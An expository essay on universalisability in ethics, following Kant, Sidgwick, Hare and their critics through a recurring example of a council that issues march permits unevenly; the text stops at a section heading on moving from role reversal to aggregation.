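# Universalisability and Consistency as Tests of Moral and Political Principles

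## What it means to hold a principle consistently

To universalise a judgement of right or wrong is to accept that it holds in every case that is the same in the relevant respects, whoever is involved. Philosophers call the requirement to do so universalisability. Versions of it appear in the Golden Rule of the Gospels, in Immanuel Kant's ethics and in everyday complaints about double standards. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much the requirement can establish. Some have taken it to be the foundation of all morality, and others a point of logic that people with very bad principles can satisfy as easily as anyone else.

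Suppose two groups apply to a city council for permits to march along the same route on successive Saturdays, and their marches carry the same risks to traffic and public order. The council grants a permit to the group it likes and refuses one to the group it dislikes, citing public safety.

Most people would call the council inconsistent, but the word covers several faults. *Consistency and Ethics*, a short 1988 guide from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, distinguishes them. One fault is to hold standards that conflict. The guide's example is an employee who thinks it wrong to disobey an employer and also wrong to harm innocent people, and whose employer then insists on a project that might harm innocent people. Council members would be in the same position if they believed both that every peaceful group may march and that no march may offend the residents. These beliefs are not strictly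 contradictory, since the council could keep both in a town where no peaceful group ever offended anybody. They conflict only when a peaceful group's march would offend residents, and then one of them has to give way.

Another fault, which the guide considers more important, is to apply a standard in one situation but not in a relevantly similar one. Its example is a homeowner who claims the right to live in any neighbourhood but opposes the sale of the house next door to a group of people with intellectual disabilities. The council's treatment of the two marches looks like a clear case of this fault. Finally, people can fail to act on the principles they profess, which is a failure of integrity. The council has this fault too if it has announced that it never considers a group's message.

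These faults often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A council member might sincerely believe that both groups should be allowed to march, yet vote against the disliked group because she fears losing her seat. She judges the groups alike but does not act on that judgement. A council that openly declared "we license our friends" would have the opposite fault, since it would be acting on its stated principle but judging like cases differently. Most of the philosophical argument about universalisability concerns the demand to judge like cases alike.

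Yet breaking that demand is not obviously inconsistent. "This group may march" and "that group may not" are judgements about different groups, so both can be true without contradiction. Bennett (1960), in *Moral Argument*, grants that two particular moral judgements with different subjects never conflict as they stand. They can conflict only through a universal principle. If someone asks the council why it refused the permit, it has to give a reason, such as that the march would block the main road for two hours. But then it seems to accept that it should refuse every march that does so, and the march it allowed also blocked the main road for two hours. The council can concede that it should have refused both, withdraw the refusal, or reply that it stated its principle badly and meant to refuse marches that block the road *and* carry a message most residents reject.

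Bennett considers this last move fair, because people often accept a principle before they can put it into words, and questioning may bring them nearer to it. He also accepts that someone who argues this way need never lose, since there is always another condition to add. But the argument can make the original judgement harder to defend. The council may find that it does not actually believe a group's message should matter, and so cannot keep its original judgement. Or it may believe this but be unwilling to tell the voters. Bennett calls both results embarrassment. The first is surely the more interesting, since it means that people can discover by argument alone that a sincere moral judgement does not fit with the rest of what they think.

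### Universal and general

In ordinary speech "universal" and "general" are close to synonyms. The British philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) pulled them apart, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* rates his clarity on the matter as his "most important non-disputable contribution to philosophy". A principle is universal if it names no individual. It is general if it covers a wide class of people or acts, which is a matter of degree. "Always tell the truth" is a very general principle. "Always give true evidence" is more specific, and "Always give true evidence on oath" more specific again. Yet all three are equally universal, because none of them mentions a particular person, court or country. "Everyone except my brother should tell the truth" covers almost the whole human race and is not universal. (A name may appear if it only serves to mark out a kind, as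 in "people like Socrates", though the kind will be rather vague.)

Given this distinction, a universal principle can include exceptions, which answers the common complaint that universal principles must be rigid while real morality is full of exceptions. Hare (1952), in *The Language of Morals*, gives the example "Never (or never under certain conditions) say what is false", which is universal with or without the words in brackets. "Never say what is false, except to save a life" binds everybody in all the cases it covers, and a lie that saves a life falls outside it. Richard Holton adds that, as a matter of logic, a simple universal generalisation can have counterexamples but cannot have exceptions. If even one lie is permissible, then "Never say what is false" is mistaken as it stands, and anyone who holds it must either rewrite it or give it up. Holton also develops an account of defeasible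 rules, which can have exceptions and still hold. A good deal of everyday moral talk probably relies on such rules, but someone who wants to test a principle by universalising it does better to write the exceptions in.

So the council may exempt from its traffic rules funeral processions, small marches, or marches that keep to the pavement, but it may not exempt the Riverside Choir just because it is the Riverside Choir.

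Preferring a specific principle to a general one is not always evasive. In an early essay quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare remarked that it is harder to accept a command like "Never tell lies" than to decide against telling one particular lie. Accepting the command means deciding countless cases whose details nobody yet knows, and a person who cannot decide whether to tell one particular lie is in no position to decide all of those.

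A council could abuse this freedom to favour its friends by writing a rule for "groups with forty-one members, founded in a leap year, that march behind a green banner", which names nobody but fits only one group. Bennett discusses an extreme version, where the principle contains a complete description of the case at issue. He rules this out by stipulating that a principle may mention only some of the case's features, but admits that this achieves little, since an incomplete description can still be so detailed that no second case will ever fit it. His real answer is that anyone who puts forward such a principle must sincerely claim that the leap year and the green banner matter. This answer depends on the idea of a relevant difference, meaning a difference between two cases that justifies judging them differently. The form of a principle cannot show whether the differences it mentions are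 relevant.

### Two everyday questions

When the council refuses the permit, the applicants may well protest: "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" A council member might answer: "What if everyone did that? If every group in the city marched, nobody would ever get to work." Each side probably thinks that it has met the other's point. In fact they are asking for different thought experiments. The applicants want the council to imagine one refusal, with the council on the receiving end. The council member is imagining a great many marches at once. (It is also an odd defence, because if the danger of everyone marching is a reason to refuse a permit, it was a reason to refuse the favoured group.)

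Each question stands for a family of tests. A *universal applicability test* judges an act by a standard that holds for each person who might do it, whatever others do. A *universal practice test* judges an act by what would follow if everyone did it or felt free to do it. A little notation makes the difference easier to see. Let Mx mean that person x follows the principle M, let C be some condition that we want the result to meet, and read □ as "in every possible situation":

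- Universal applicability: □ ∀x C(Mx). For each person x, x's following M meets the condition.
- Universal practice: □ C(∀x Mx). Everyone's following M, taken together, meets the condition.

The two lines differ only in the position of "for every person". In the universal applicability test it is outside the condition, so we check people one at a time, including those whose neighbours ignore the principle. In the universal practice test it is inside the condition, so we check only the world in which everybody complies.

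For many acts, the universal practice test and the universal applicability test give the same result. If each person who drops litter does the same small amount of harm regardless of what others do, then a thousand people do a thousand times as much, and an act that fails one test will fail the other. The results differ when the effect of an act depends on how many people join in. For example, if every group in a city followed the principle "March peacefully, and bring no stewards", nobody would attack anybody's march and stewards would have nothing to do, so the principle passes a universal practice test whose only criterion is whether people get hurt. But if one group regularly broke up other people's marches, a group that followed the principle would expose its members to injury, so the principle fails the universal applicability test by the same criterion.

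Both tests are incomplete until someone specifies C. It could be that the act does no more harm than good, that the agent's own purpose remains achievable, or that nobody affected could reasonably object. "How would you like it?" suggests specifying C by role reversal, which means asking whether one would accept the principle in the position of each person it affects. "What if everyone did that?" implies only that the outcome would be bad, without specifying in what way.

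### From the Golden Rule to Hare

The best-known ancestor of these tests is the Golden Rule, that you should do to others as you would have them do to you. In Matthew's Gospel, the saying continues that this is the whole of the law and the prophets. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, some moralists have concluded that ethics consists only of consistency between what we think appropriate for others and for ourselves.

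Kant wanted a stricter test than the Golden Rule. As Onora O'Neill notes in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Universalism in ethics* (1998), he dismissed the rule as trivial in a footnote and allowed no appeal to anyone's desires or happiness in deciding what duty requires. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he tells us to act only on a maxim that we can at the same time will as a universal law. A maxim, in Kant's sense, is the principle on which a person acts, stating what the person does, in what circumstances and for what purpose.

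Kant's description of ordinary wrongdoing fits the council rather well. He says that when we break a duty, we still want it to stand for everyone else, but we "take the liberty of making an exception for ourselves". He adds that this reduces a universal principle to a merely general one, meaning one that holds for the most part. Hare uses "general" differently.

Kant may not have kept to a single idea of universality. Forschler argues in *From Supervenience to "Universal Law"* that Kant starts from the idea that if certain circumstances justify an act for one agent, they justify it for any agent in those circumstances, but that his formula of universal law replaces this idea with a quite different requirement. If Forschler is right, the confusion between the two everyday questions goes back to Kant's famous formula.

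The version with the fewest extra commitments comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he argues that the Golden Rule is imprecise, because someone might want another's help in doing wrong and be quite willing to return the favour. Saying that we should treat others only as we think it right for them to treat us does little to fix this, because two people's natures and circumstances may differ. A parent may send a small child to bed, for example, but not the reverse. Sidgwick therefore settles on a negative principle, often called his axiom of justice. If it would be wrong for B to treat A in a certain way, it cannot be right for A to treat B that way just because they are separate people. There must be some difference in their natures or circumstances that gives a reasonable ground for the difference in treatment.

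Sidgwick thought this self-evident but made only modest claims for it. He says it places a burden of proof on anyone who treats another person in a way that he would complain of himself. He also thought it useful against self-deception, because strong desire makes us too ready to believe that we ought to do what we want to do, and asking whether any similar person in similar circumstances ought to do the same will often dispel that belief. But he refused to follow Kant in deriving all particular duties from a test of this kind, and compared doing so to treating formal logic as a complete criterion of truth. Nearly everyone who acts conscientiously could sincerely will that the whole world adopt his or her maxim, yet conscientious people disagree about what someone should do in the same situation. Unless whatever anyone thinks right is right, some of them must be mistaken. This seems a strong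 objection to treating the test as sufficient, but not to the more modest claim that a maxim which fails the test is wrong.

The word "universalisability" dates only from the 1950s, when Hare used it as the title of a 1954–55 paper. Sidgwick had treated the idea as a self-evident truth, whereas Hare held, in Bennett's summary, that "universalisable" is part of the meaning of "moral". On this view, a council member who says that the disliked group ought not to march, but accepts no principle that would apply to anyone else, has not made a moral judgement, even though she used the word "ought". Hare later argued that this claim, combined with his view that moral judgements prescribe action, leads to a form of utilitarianism.

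### A rule of logic, or something more?

"Treat like cases alike" is a formal principle because it requires judgements to be consistent with one another but doesn't specify what is good or right. A substantive principle specifies what is good, right or owed, so it can be used to decide cases. Kant makes a similar distinction when he calls practical principles formal if they set aside the particular ends people happen to have, and material if they rest on such ends.

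The formal principle requires the council to decide both applications the same way unless it can point to a relevant difference. It does not determine whether the council should grant both or refuse both, and a council that banned every march would still be even-handed. To choose between granting and refusing, the council needs a substantive principle such as "Residents may march peacefully, whatever their cause", which a person could reject without making a logical error. Sidgwick noticed the same limit in the administration of law, where impartiality matters a great deal but does not help anyone decide which rules to apply. He also pointed out that the axiom of justice belongs to utilitarianism as much as to the theories that oppose it, so it is hard to see how the axiom alone could settle the dispute between them. To conclude that one person's good matters no more than another's, he used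 a separate axiom.

The philosophers who relied most on universalisability disagreed about its power. Kant believed that all duties could be derived from his one imperative. Hare (1963), in *Freedom and reason*, maintains that universalisability is a logical thesis from which no substantive moral conclusion follows. Yet in much of the book he combines it with other premises to argue against real moral positions, and the final chapter is about race.

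Suppose the council stops pretending that it refuses permits for public safety and adopts this principle: any council may refuse a permit to any group it dislikes. The principle names no particular person or group. The members apply it evenly and openly, and they say, apparently sincerely, that they would accept a refusal themselves if their opponents came to power. They seem to have fully met the demand for consistency, yet many people will still think the principle is bad. Is the demand to universalise only a rule of logic, or can it rule out principles like this one?

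## Treating like cases alike, and which differences count

In its weakest form, the demand to universalise asks so little that the council could meet it without changing a single decision. It says that if an act is wrong, then any act with exactly the same non-moral features is also wrong. To put this more precisely, let B be the set of non-moral features that an act can have, such as its motive, its results and the number of people it harms. Then for any two possible acts x and y:

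- If x and y have exactly the same features in B, then x is wrong if and only if y is wrong.

B contains only features that different acts could share. If "being Councillor Hughes's decision" belonged to it, nobody else's decision could match hers, and the thesis would never apply to two people at once. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, gives Hare's version in similar terms, on which a judgement about one situation commits the speaker to a similar judgement about any other situation, real or imagined, that is exactly like it apart from being a different one.

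### Supervenience

The usual basis for this thin thesis is supervenience. One family of features supervenes on another if things cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who embezzles a client's money. If we hold fixed the amount, the method, the trust that customers placed in him and all the consequences, it seems that no second embezzlement could be exactly like the first except that it was right. The same goes for any other act, however grave or trivial. It would be odd if each of these were a separate coincidence, so the natural conclusion is that things never differ morally without differing in some other way. Sidgwick gave a further reason. We may have to accept that some physical facts just happen to be so, but he thought that in matters of right and wrong we "cannot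 admit a similar unexplained variation".

Supervenience is a claim about acts, whereas universalisability is a claim about the people who judge them, namely that anyone who judges two exactly similar acts differently has made a mistake. The mistake could be a false belief, an unjustified belief, a misuse of moral words or a moral failing. Hare thought it was a misuse of words. Lemasters's *Hare on Universalizability* reconstructs his argument from Hare's first two books. The argument starts from ordinary description. Someone who calls a thing red must be ready to call anything else red that is like it in the relevant respects, because the rule for using "red" is universal. Moral words also have descriptive meaning, since we call acts good or wrong on account of their other features, so the same requirement applies to them. On this view, breaking the rule is a logical error rather than a moral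 one. Hare also recognises a moral thesis about universalising, but he denies that it follows from the logical one.

Hare took the thesis to be one of logic. If a friend told us that two acts were exactly alike except that one was right and the other wrong, we would probably wonder whether she understood the words, which is some evidence for his view. But we might react this way only because the thesis is so obvious that a misunderstanding seems the kindest explanation, and a philosopher who argues against supervenience does not seem confused about English. Alasdair MacIntyre similarly objected to Hare that we may blame people for moral inconsistency, but we don't find what they say meaningless. On the other hand, Väyrynen (2016) counts aesthetic and prudential values among the things that supervene. If an exact duplicate of a prudent investment must also be prudent, the thesis can hardly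 express a specifically moral ideal such as fairness, and it looks more like a condition on any evaluation that rests on reasons.

A few philosophers doubt even the thin thesis. Alison Hills argues that we can imagine a kindly lie being permissible and can also imagine the same lie being wrong, so we can apparently conceive of two identical lies that differ morally. She suggests that we find this harder with Hitler's crimes only because we are unwilling to imagine them as right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that someone who has forgotten the atomic number of plutonium can imagine it being any of several numbers, but does not think that one plutonium atom could have ten more protons than another. This seems a good reply, because being unsure which verdict on the lie is correct is different from thinking that both could be.

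### Exactly alike and relevantly alike

The thin thesis almost never applies, because no two actual acts are exactly alike. The two marches take place on different Saturdays, with different people and banners, so the council can accept the thesis and still license only its friends' marches. Supervenience is even compatible with the principle that everyone ought always to do what I want, because a difference in what I want is a non-moral difference. The restriction to features that different acts could share rules out that principle as it stands, but the principle can be reworded using a description that fits only me.

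Supervenience also does not help anyone work out which features matter. A complete description of the embezzlement would include the colour of the manager's tie, and supervenience does not separate such details from the relevant ones. It means only that moral and non-moral features vary together, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that philosophers now widely agree this does not fully capture what it is for one thing to determine another.

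Anyone who wants to criticise the council therefore needs the stronger principle that *relevantly* similar cases call for the same judgement. The American philosopher M. G. Singer defended such a principle, which Loginov (2018) explains with two examples in *The Discussion on the Principle of Universalizability*. A person without legs has no duty to go to the aid of someone who is drowning, and neither does anyone else without legs. But if a man demands special treatment because he descends from a certain family, the descendants of every other family can demand it too, unless he can show why his family is different.

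Singer's principle forbids us to treat people differently "without special reason", and Hare complained that this phrase leaves the rule empty. But Hare's own formula speaks of likeness in "the relevant respects", and it is hard to see why that is any better off. Having no legs matters to whether someone must attempt a rescue and does not matter to whether she may vote. No feature is relevant or irrelevant in itself, so a full account of which differences count, and for what, would contain most of a moral theory. (The legal scholar Peter Westen later drew a similar conclusion about equality, which he called an empty idea.)

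### Rules that fit one person

A councillor can propose a rule that favours only himself, just as the rule about leap years and green banners favoured the council's friends. Suppose he is the only resident who was born at sea and has six toes on his left foot, and he proposes that any resident with both features may march without a permit. He can sincerely say that his rule applies to everyone.

Legislators have sometimes worded a rule in general terms to single out a particular case. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek discusses an example from the German customs tariff of 1902. Under its most-favoured-nation treaties, Germany had to extend to many countries any concession that it made to one. The tariff set a special rate for brown or dappled cattle that grew up at least 300 metres above sea level and spent at least a month of every summer at 800 metres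 or higher. These terms favoured Swiss cattle without naming Switzerland. The rate was formally open to Danish farmers too, but cattle raised in Denmark could not qualify, because the country's highest hill is about 170 metres above sea level.

Hayek wanted laws to be abstract and to apply equally to all, but he conceded that lawmakers can always refine a classification in abstract terms until it covers only known people, or even one person. He also conceded that nobody had found an entirely satisfactory test for which classifications are compatible with equality before the law. He called the common answer, that a law must not make irrelevant distinctions, little more than "evading the issue". His critic Ronald Hamowy concluded that leaving proper names out of a law does not protect particular people or groups.

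A law can properly mention altitude. A subsidy for farmers who work steep mountain pastures, for example, could refer to it because height makes their work harder. But the tariff is suspect because of why its drafters chose the description. If Danish farmers had found a way to meet its terms, the drafters would presumably have changed them.

### Is universalisability trivial?

In *The Trivializability of Universalizability* (1968), Don Locke argued that examples like these show that Hare's thesis amounts only to the claim that "cases are alike, morally or in any other respect, unless they are different". Suppose I ought to see a production of *Hamlet* because I would enjoy it. It follows only that other people ought to see it if they would enjoy it too. It does not follow that everyone in the same situation ought to do the same thing, because their tastes and beliefs may give them different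 reasons. Hare requires us to have reasons but sets no limit on what can be a reason. Locke imagines a man who claims that he should rule because his name is Nimrod Q. Poindexter, and who accepts the universal prescription that anyone with that name ought to rule. If Hare replies that a name is not morally relevant, he brings a moral premise into an argument that he said was purely logical.

One repair is to ban proper names from moral principles, as Hare's definition of "universal" already does. It is doubtful whether the ban rules out even the Nimrod case, since many people can have the same name, and it certainly does not rule out the tariff or the six-toed councillor. Singer noticed that the ban is also easy to get around, by changing "In England it is illegal to marry one's sister" to "In any country like England, it is illegal to marry one's sister". Locke thought that the ban might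 also exclude too much. A believer in the divine right of kings holds that one particular man ought to rule, and this is presumably a moral view, even if a mistaken one. The believer could say instead that whoever God appoints ought to rule, which names no king, but Locke objects that Hare never shows why a moral principle must take that form.

A more promising repair is to require that the feature explain the verdict. Alan Gewirth, in *The non-trivializability of universalizability* (1969), replied to Locke that a reason has to be specific and relevant, and that rigged reasons are either unspecific or irrelevant. He also saw that a reason can legitimately fit only one person. Some such reasons are comparative. If the sickest patient should have the last hospital bed because she is the sickest, then the next sickest has a weaker claim of the same kind. Others cite a unique property that resembles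 properties other people have. Requiring an explanation shows what is wrong with citing the councillor's toes, which have nothing to do with why marches need permits. But it works only against people who do not believe their own explanations. A councillor may sincerely think that a group's ancestry makes its marches less worthy of protection. In his view the ancestry explains the refusal, and anyone who tells him that it is irrelevant is disagreeing with him about morality rather than pointing out a logical error.

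Hare preferred to ask whether the speaker would accept the principle in imagined cases, including ones where other people have the convenient feature. The councillor would have to accept that if his rivals had six toes and he had five, they could march freely and he could not. This is a good way to expose a rule that someone has rigged for his own benefit, but it fails against a person who consistently says that with the wrong ancestors he would deserve no better himself. Locke objected that some people cannot put themselves in the imagined case at all. He thought a white South African under apartheid could not really imagine being Black, with a different upbringing and different desires. Lemasters answers that Hare asks only what the speaker says now, as himself, about a case in which the principle would count against him. That seems a fair answer to Locke, but it does not answer the consistent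 bigot.

Hayek suggests two similar tests for law. The first is whether people inside and outside a group that the law singles out both accept the distinction as legitimate. The second is whether we can foresee how the law will affect particular people. The cattle tariff plainly fails the second test, but so does a law that reserves parking spaces for wheelchair users in a village where everybody knows who they are. Laws against burglary may fail the first test, because burglars may not accept laws that single them out.

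Lemasters defends Hare by saying that he meant universalisability only to help each person judge consistently, not to make people agree. This is true of the thesis itself, but anyone who offers this defence concedes that logic alone cannot separate good reasons from bad ones, so part of Locke's charge survives. Still, even a trivial rule can have significant consequences for the person who has to follow it. Nimrod is committed to accepting that if a second Nimrod Q. Poindexter turns up, he ought to rule as well. Someone who gives a more ordinary reason takes on many more commitments, and may well find some of them unacceptable.

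### Acts beyond duty

In *What Morality Is Not* (1957), MacIntyre objected that universalisability demands too much, whereas the objections so far have been that it demands too little. He argued that people make some moral judgements that they have no intention of extending to others. On the way back from the South Pole in 1912, Captain Lawrence Oates was badly frostbitten and slowing his companions down, so he walked out of the tent to die. Philosophers call such an act supererogatory, or beyond duty. MacIntyre denied that it makes sense to say Oates did what he ought to have done. Yet Oates surely made a moral decision, and many people who admire it would never tell another sick explorer that he ought to do the same.

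MacIntyre also imagined a pacifist who says that he ought not to fight but that he cannot condemn responsible people who do. He may have moral reasons for refusing to lay down rules for others. Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student choosing between joining the Free French and staying with his mother seems similar, since the student can choose without holding that anyone who chose differently would be to blame. MacIntyre concluded that Hare had taken one kind of morality, the liberal kind that judges everybody by the same standard, and built it into the meaning of "moral".

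Lemasters replies that if Oates thought "I ought to do this", the logic of "ought" committed him to the same judgement about anyone relevantly like him. That position is consistent, but it turns heroism into a duty, which MacIntyre found absurd. It seems better to universalise the judgement that anyone in Oates's condition may leave the tent but does not have to, and deserves admiration for doing so. This judgement is as universal as a prohibition on murder. Someone would violate universalisability by calling the act heroic in Oates but foolish in another man with the same injuries and aims.

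Oates's case may not even be a clear example of an act beyond duty. According to *What Morality is* (Maclean, 1984), members of Scott's expedition apparently had to declare beforehand that they were ready to sacrifice their lives in such circumstances. If so, Oates was partly keeping his word, and that would be a relevant difference between him and an explorer who had made no such declaration.

Locke, who opposed Hare's thesis, gave a good answer to the cases of the student and the pacifist. He distinguished judging that an act is wrong from blaming the person who does it. The student can think it would be wrong for someone else in his position to stay at home, yet understand that person's decision and not blame him for it. Alternatively, the student might adopt the principle that anyone who sincerely believes he ought to stay should stay. That principle is also universal, but it implies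 that nobody who follows a sincere conviction in such a case can be mistaken, and most pacifists probably think that soldiers are mistaken.

Christian Ethics Today's *If It's Right for You Is It Right for Me* accepts that the requirement is, in some contexts, a demand for fairness, but limits it to duties of perfect obligation, which are strict duties that leave us no choice about when to perform them. This limit seems unnecessary once we allow that permissions and praise can be universal as well as duties.

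### Captain Vere's decision

Peter Winch presented a harder case in *The Universalizability of Moral Judgements* (1965), which criticised Sidgwick's axiom of justice, among other targets. The case comes from *Billy Budd*, Herman Melville's story of a British warship in 1797, soon after mutinies in the fleet. The master-at-arms, Claggart, falsely accuses the young sailor Billy Budd of plotting mutiny. Billy's stammer stops him from replying, so he strikes Claggart, and the blow kills him. The penalty is death. Captain Vere believes that Billy is innocent before God, but decides that he must hang.

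Winch asked himself what he would have done, and concluded that he could not have condemned Billy. He meant that he would have found it morally impossible, not that he would have lacked the nerve. Yet he did not think that Vere had acted wrongly. Many moral realists, who believe that moral judgements state facts, would insist that either Vere or Winch must be mistaken, probably because he has misperceived the situation. Christopher Cowley, who describes this realist response in *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability*, thinks that nobody has successfully refuted Winch.

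An essay in The Montreal Review notes that Winch exempts only a certain class of first-person moral judgements from universalisability. A spectator who condemns one captain and excuses another still has to point to a difference between them. But when people face a terrible choice themselves, they also learn in deciding what they can do and still live with. Many of us have probably thought "I can't do that" without meaning that nobody should.

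Konstantin Kolenda objected that if Vere's decision had any moral content, he must have thought it correct "for him or for any other captain". But Winch denies exactly this, so the objection does little against him. Lilian Alweiss, in *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003), argues that people face moral dilemmas only where moral theory fails to supply an answer, and that the example therefore cannot show that moral issues have a force independent of theory. She takes Vere to be caught between a moral duty and a political one. Lynette Reid disputes this reading in *The Ethical and the Political in the Dilemma of Winch's Vere*, saying that Winch meant the choice to illustrate a contradiction between the inner and the outer.

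Perhaps the best reply to Winch is to count what is morally possible for a person as one of the relevant features. The principle might then be that a captain ought not to condemn an innocent man if he could do so only by betraying himself, but may enforce the law if he can bring himself to do it. This principle applies to every captain, and it allows that Vere and Winch were both right. Some of Winch's defenders describe his central idea in much the same way, saying that what is right for people can depend on what is morally possible for them.

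But on this reply, Vere could not have consulted the principle in advance, because he learned what was possible for him only by making the decision. Universalisability does seem idle in this case, as Winch complained, since it gives Vere no help with his choice. The principle may also be too permissive, because a captain who found it morally impossible to show anyone mercy could appeal to it as well.

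### Particularism

Jonathan Dancy objects to moral principles in general. He is the leading defender of particularism, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or not at all, in another. Particularists call this view holism about reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it in one case, a reason not to in a second, and no reason either way in a third. If the remark would also be offensive, the offence may *defeat* the reason, so that the humour no longer counts at all. A receptive audience may *enable* the reason without being a further reason itself. If the company is too gloomy, that may *intensify* the reason.

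The argument is most persuasive when someone tries to list the exceptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* uses the example of the principle that killing is wrong. The principle needs an exception for self-defence, and that exception needs its own exception for people who use far more force than they need. The exceptions may never end. Particularists add that brilliant philosophers have searched for true moral principles for centuries without agreeing on any, and suggest that there may be none to find.

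Generalists, who defend principles, answer the argument from holism by saying that reasons may depend on context in a regular way, in which case a principle can include the context. Kant arguably thought that the happiness an act would produce counts in its favour only if the happiness and the way of getting it are morally permissible. This view is holistic about happiness, but it is also a principle. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". But whether they would be accidents depends on why reasons vary with context as they do, which holism does not explain.

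Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith tried to show from supervenience that there must be principles. Take every possible natural description of a right act, and call them N₁, N₂, N₃ and so on. By supervenience, any act that fits one of these descriptions is right. So the following is true:

- For every act x, if x is N₁ or N₂ or N₃ …, then x is right.

This is only an enormous list. But we learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that we could not do this unless the descriptions on the list had something in common for us to pick up, and a statement of what they have in common would be a moral principle.

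Dancy answers that we could learn the word from typical examples instead. We learn "bird" from creatures that fly and have feathers, then extend it to penguins and bald chicks because they are similar enough. The analogy is imperfect because penguins and robins share an ancestry, whether or not speakers know it. But Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to show that learning would be impossible without a common pattern, and Dancy gives a fairly plausible account of how we might learn without one.

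Suppose, then, that Dancy is right and nobody can write down a rule that gives the correct verdict in every case. Universalisability can still be true. Dancy read Hare as holding that a feature which is a reason in one case must be the same kind of reason in every case. But Hare's thesis carries a verdict only to cases that are alike in the relevant respects, and these can include the enablers and defeaters. If a joke is fine at one dinner and cruel at another, there must be some difference between the dinners. (Dancy has also expressed doubts about supervenience itself, based on concepts such as courage, but the argument from holism does not need them.)

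Rønnow-Rasmussen reports that, on Hare's view, the principles we reach by universalising our considered judgements may be too complex to put into sentences of manageable length. Particularists can fairly say that something so long is not a principle, since nobody could use it and it would be full of irrelevant detail. But a person can judge every similar case alike without being able to state the rule, just as a fluent speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without having studied grammar.

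Moral principles may also be stated more briefly. On Holton's account of defeasible rules, they contain a tacit "that's it". For example, if an act is a lie, *and that's it*, then it is wrong. "That's it" means that no other principle supersedes this one, given the facts. Holton combines this account with a moderate particularism, on which each moral truth is explained by some principle but no finite set of principles explains them all.

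Holism weakens everyday appeals to consistency more than it weakens the thesis itself. If the council cites a group's offensive message as a reason to refuse a permit, critics will naturally point out that it granted permits to other groups whose messages were just as offensive. A particularist council could answer that the message counts against this march but did not count against the others. Yet Dancy himself allows that some features have a default status. Pain, for instance, needs no special explanation when it is bad, but there must be an explanation when it is not. If offensiveness is normally a reason to refuse, something must have stopped it from counting against the other marches, and if it normally isn't, something must have made it count here. Either way, the council has to say what that was, and its critics can check whether the same circumstance was present in the cases it decided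 differently.

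## Changing places with the people affected

When the disliked group asks the council "How would you like it?", it wants the council members to picture themselves without a permit, not just to compare two marches. Hare built a theory of moral argument on this request, and his best-known example, in *Freedom and Reason*, is about debt.

### The creditor and the debtor

A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law lets creditors put their debtors in prison, and suppose that nothing else will get either debt paid. If B says only "I will put A into prison", there may be nothing to say to him, since he has announced a plan and made no moral claim. But if he says that he *ought* to do it, Hare has an argument against him:

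1. B judges that he ought to put A in prison, because A will not pay.
2. Moral judgements are universalisable, so B must accept that anyone in his position ought to imprison a debtor who will not pay.
3. C is in that position towards B, so B must accept that C ought to put him in prison.
4. Moral judgements are also prescriptive, so B must accept "Let C put me into prison".
5. B cannot sincerely accept this.
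6. So B has to withdraw his original judgement.

A judgement is prescriptive, in Hare's sense, if nobody can sincerely accept it and then fail to act on it when the occasion comes. In *Hare's Error*, Gale quotes Hare's example of two hotels. I can agree that one of them faces the sea and still book the other, because I may not care for the sea. But if I agree that it is the better hotel and still book the other at the same price, Hare thinks I cannot have meant what I said.

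Universalisability alone would hardly trouble B. He could agree that C ought to imprison him, just as he might agree that a hotel faces the sea, and still hope that C never does. But if moral judgements are also prescriptive, agreeing commits B to wanting his own imprisonment.

It is also the more doubtful of the two requirements. People often think they ought to do something and then don't do it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls everyone's first objection to Hare's view. Hare answered that such people are either psychologically unable to act or using "ought" in a weakened sense. But a driver who has parked illegally may think the warden ought to fine her and still hope the warden walks past, and she does not seem confused about the word. If she is using it properly, B can stop at step 3, though B can then no longer complain that C wrongs him.

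B does not need to owe C anything for the argument to work. Even if he has no debts, his principle commits him to "Let me be put into prison if I am ever in A's situation", which he will probably find hard to say sincerely. The argument therefore does not rely on fear of C. According to Lemasters, Hare thinks selfish prudence becomes moral reasoning when B sets aside the fact that he is the creditor but still considers what people in each position want. This takes imagination as well as logic, and it depends on B's actual likes and dislikes, so the argument would not work on someone who enjoyed prison.

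The argument can only make B give up a moral judgement, so he can avoid it by making no moral judgements about debt, or by calling the matter morally indifferent. If he says that creditors *may* imprison their debtors if they like, he can extend that permission to C without wanting C to use it, just as a chess player can accept that her opponent may take her queen. The council's principle that any council may refuse a permit to any group it dislikes is also a permission, so the argument is much weaker against it than against a council that says it ought to refuse.

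### The fanatic

B might also reject step 5. If he is convinced enough that defaulters deserve prison, he may say "Let C put me into prison" and mean it. Hare called such a person a fanatic, meaning someone who puts an ideal before his own interests, including those he would have in his victim's place. Hare's most serious example is a Nazi who wants to exterminate the Jews and sincerely adds that he too should die if he turns out to be Jewish.

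In 1963 Hare admitted that the Nazi's prescription is universal, but he argued that people who would stand by it are extremely rare, and that many who talk this way have not properly imagined being the victim. A man without debts, for example, can easily say that he should be treated harshly if he had some. Hare's reply is reasonable if the aim is to change people's minds, and he described the logic of moral talk as "an immensely powerful engine for producing moral agreement". But one sincere fanatic is enough to show that a person can meet both of Hare's requirements and still hold a monstrous view.

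Hare later tried to close the gap, most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He now treated an ideal as one more preference, though one about how everyone should live or be treated. Its weight depends on how many people hold it and how strongly. The Nazi's wish for a world without Jews therefore counts alongside his victims' wish to live. If he lets his ideal override desires that are stronger or more widely held, he is favouring himself, which Hare regarded as a kind of egoism. A fanatic's ideal could prevail only if it outweighed all the opposing preferences, which Hare thought possible but improbable.

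### From changing places to adding up
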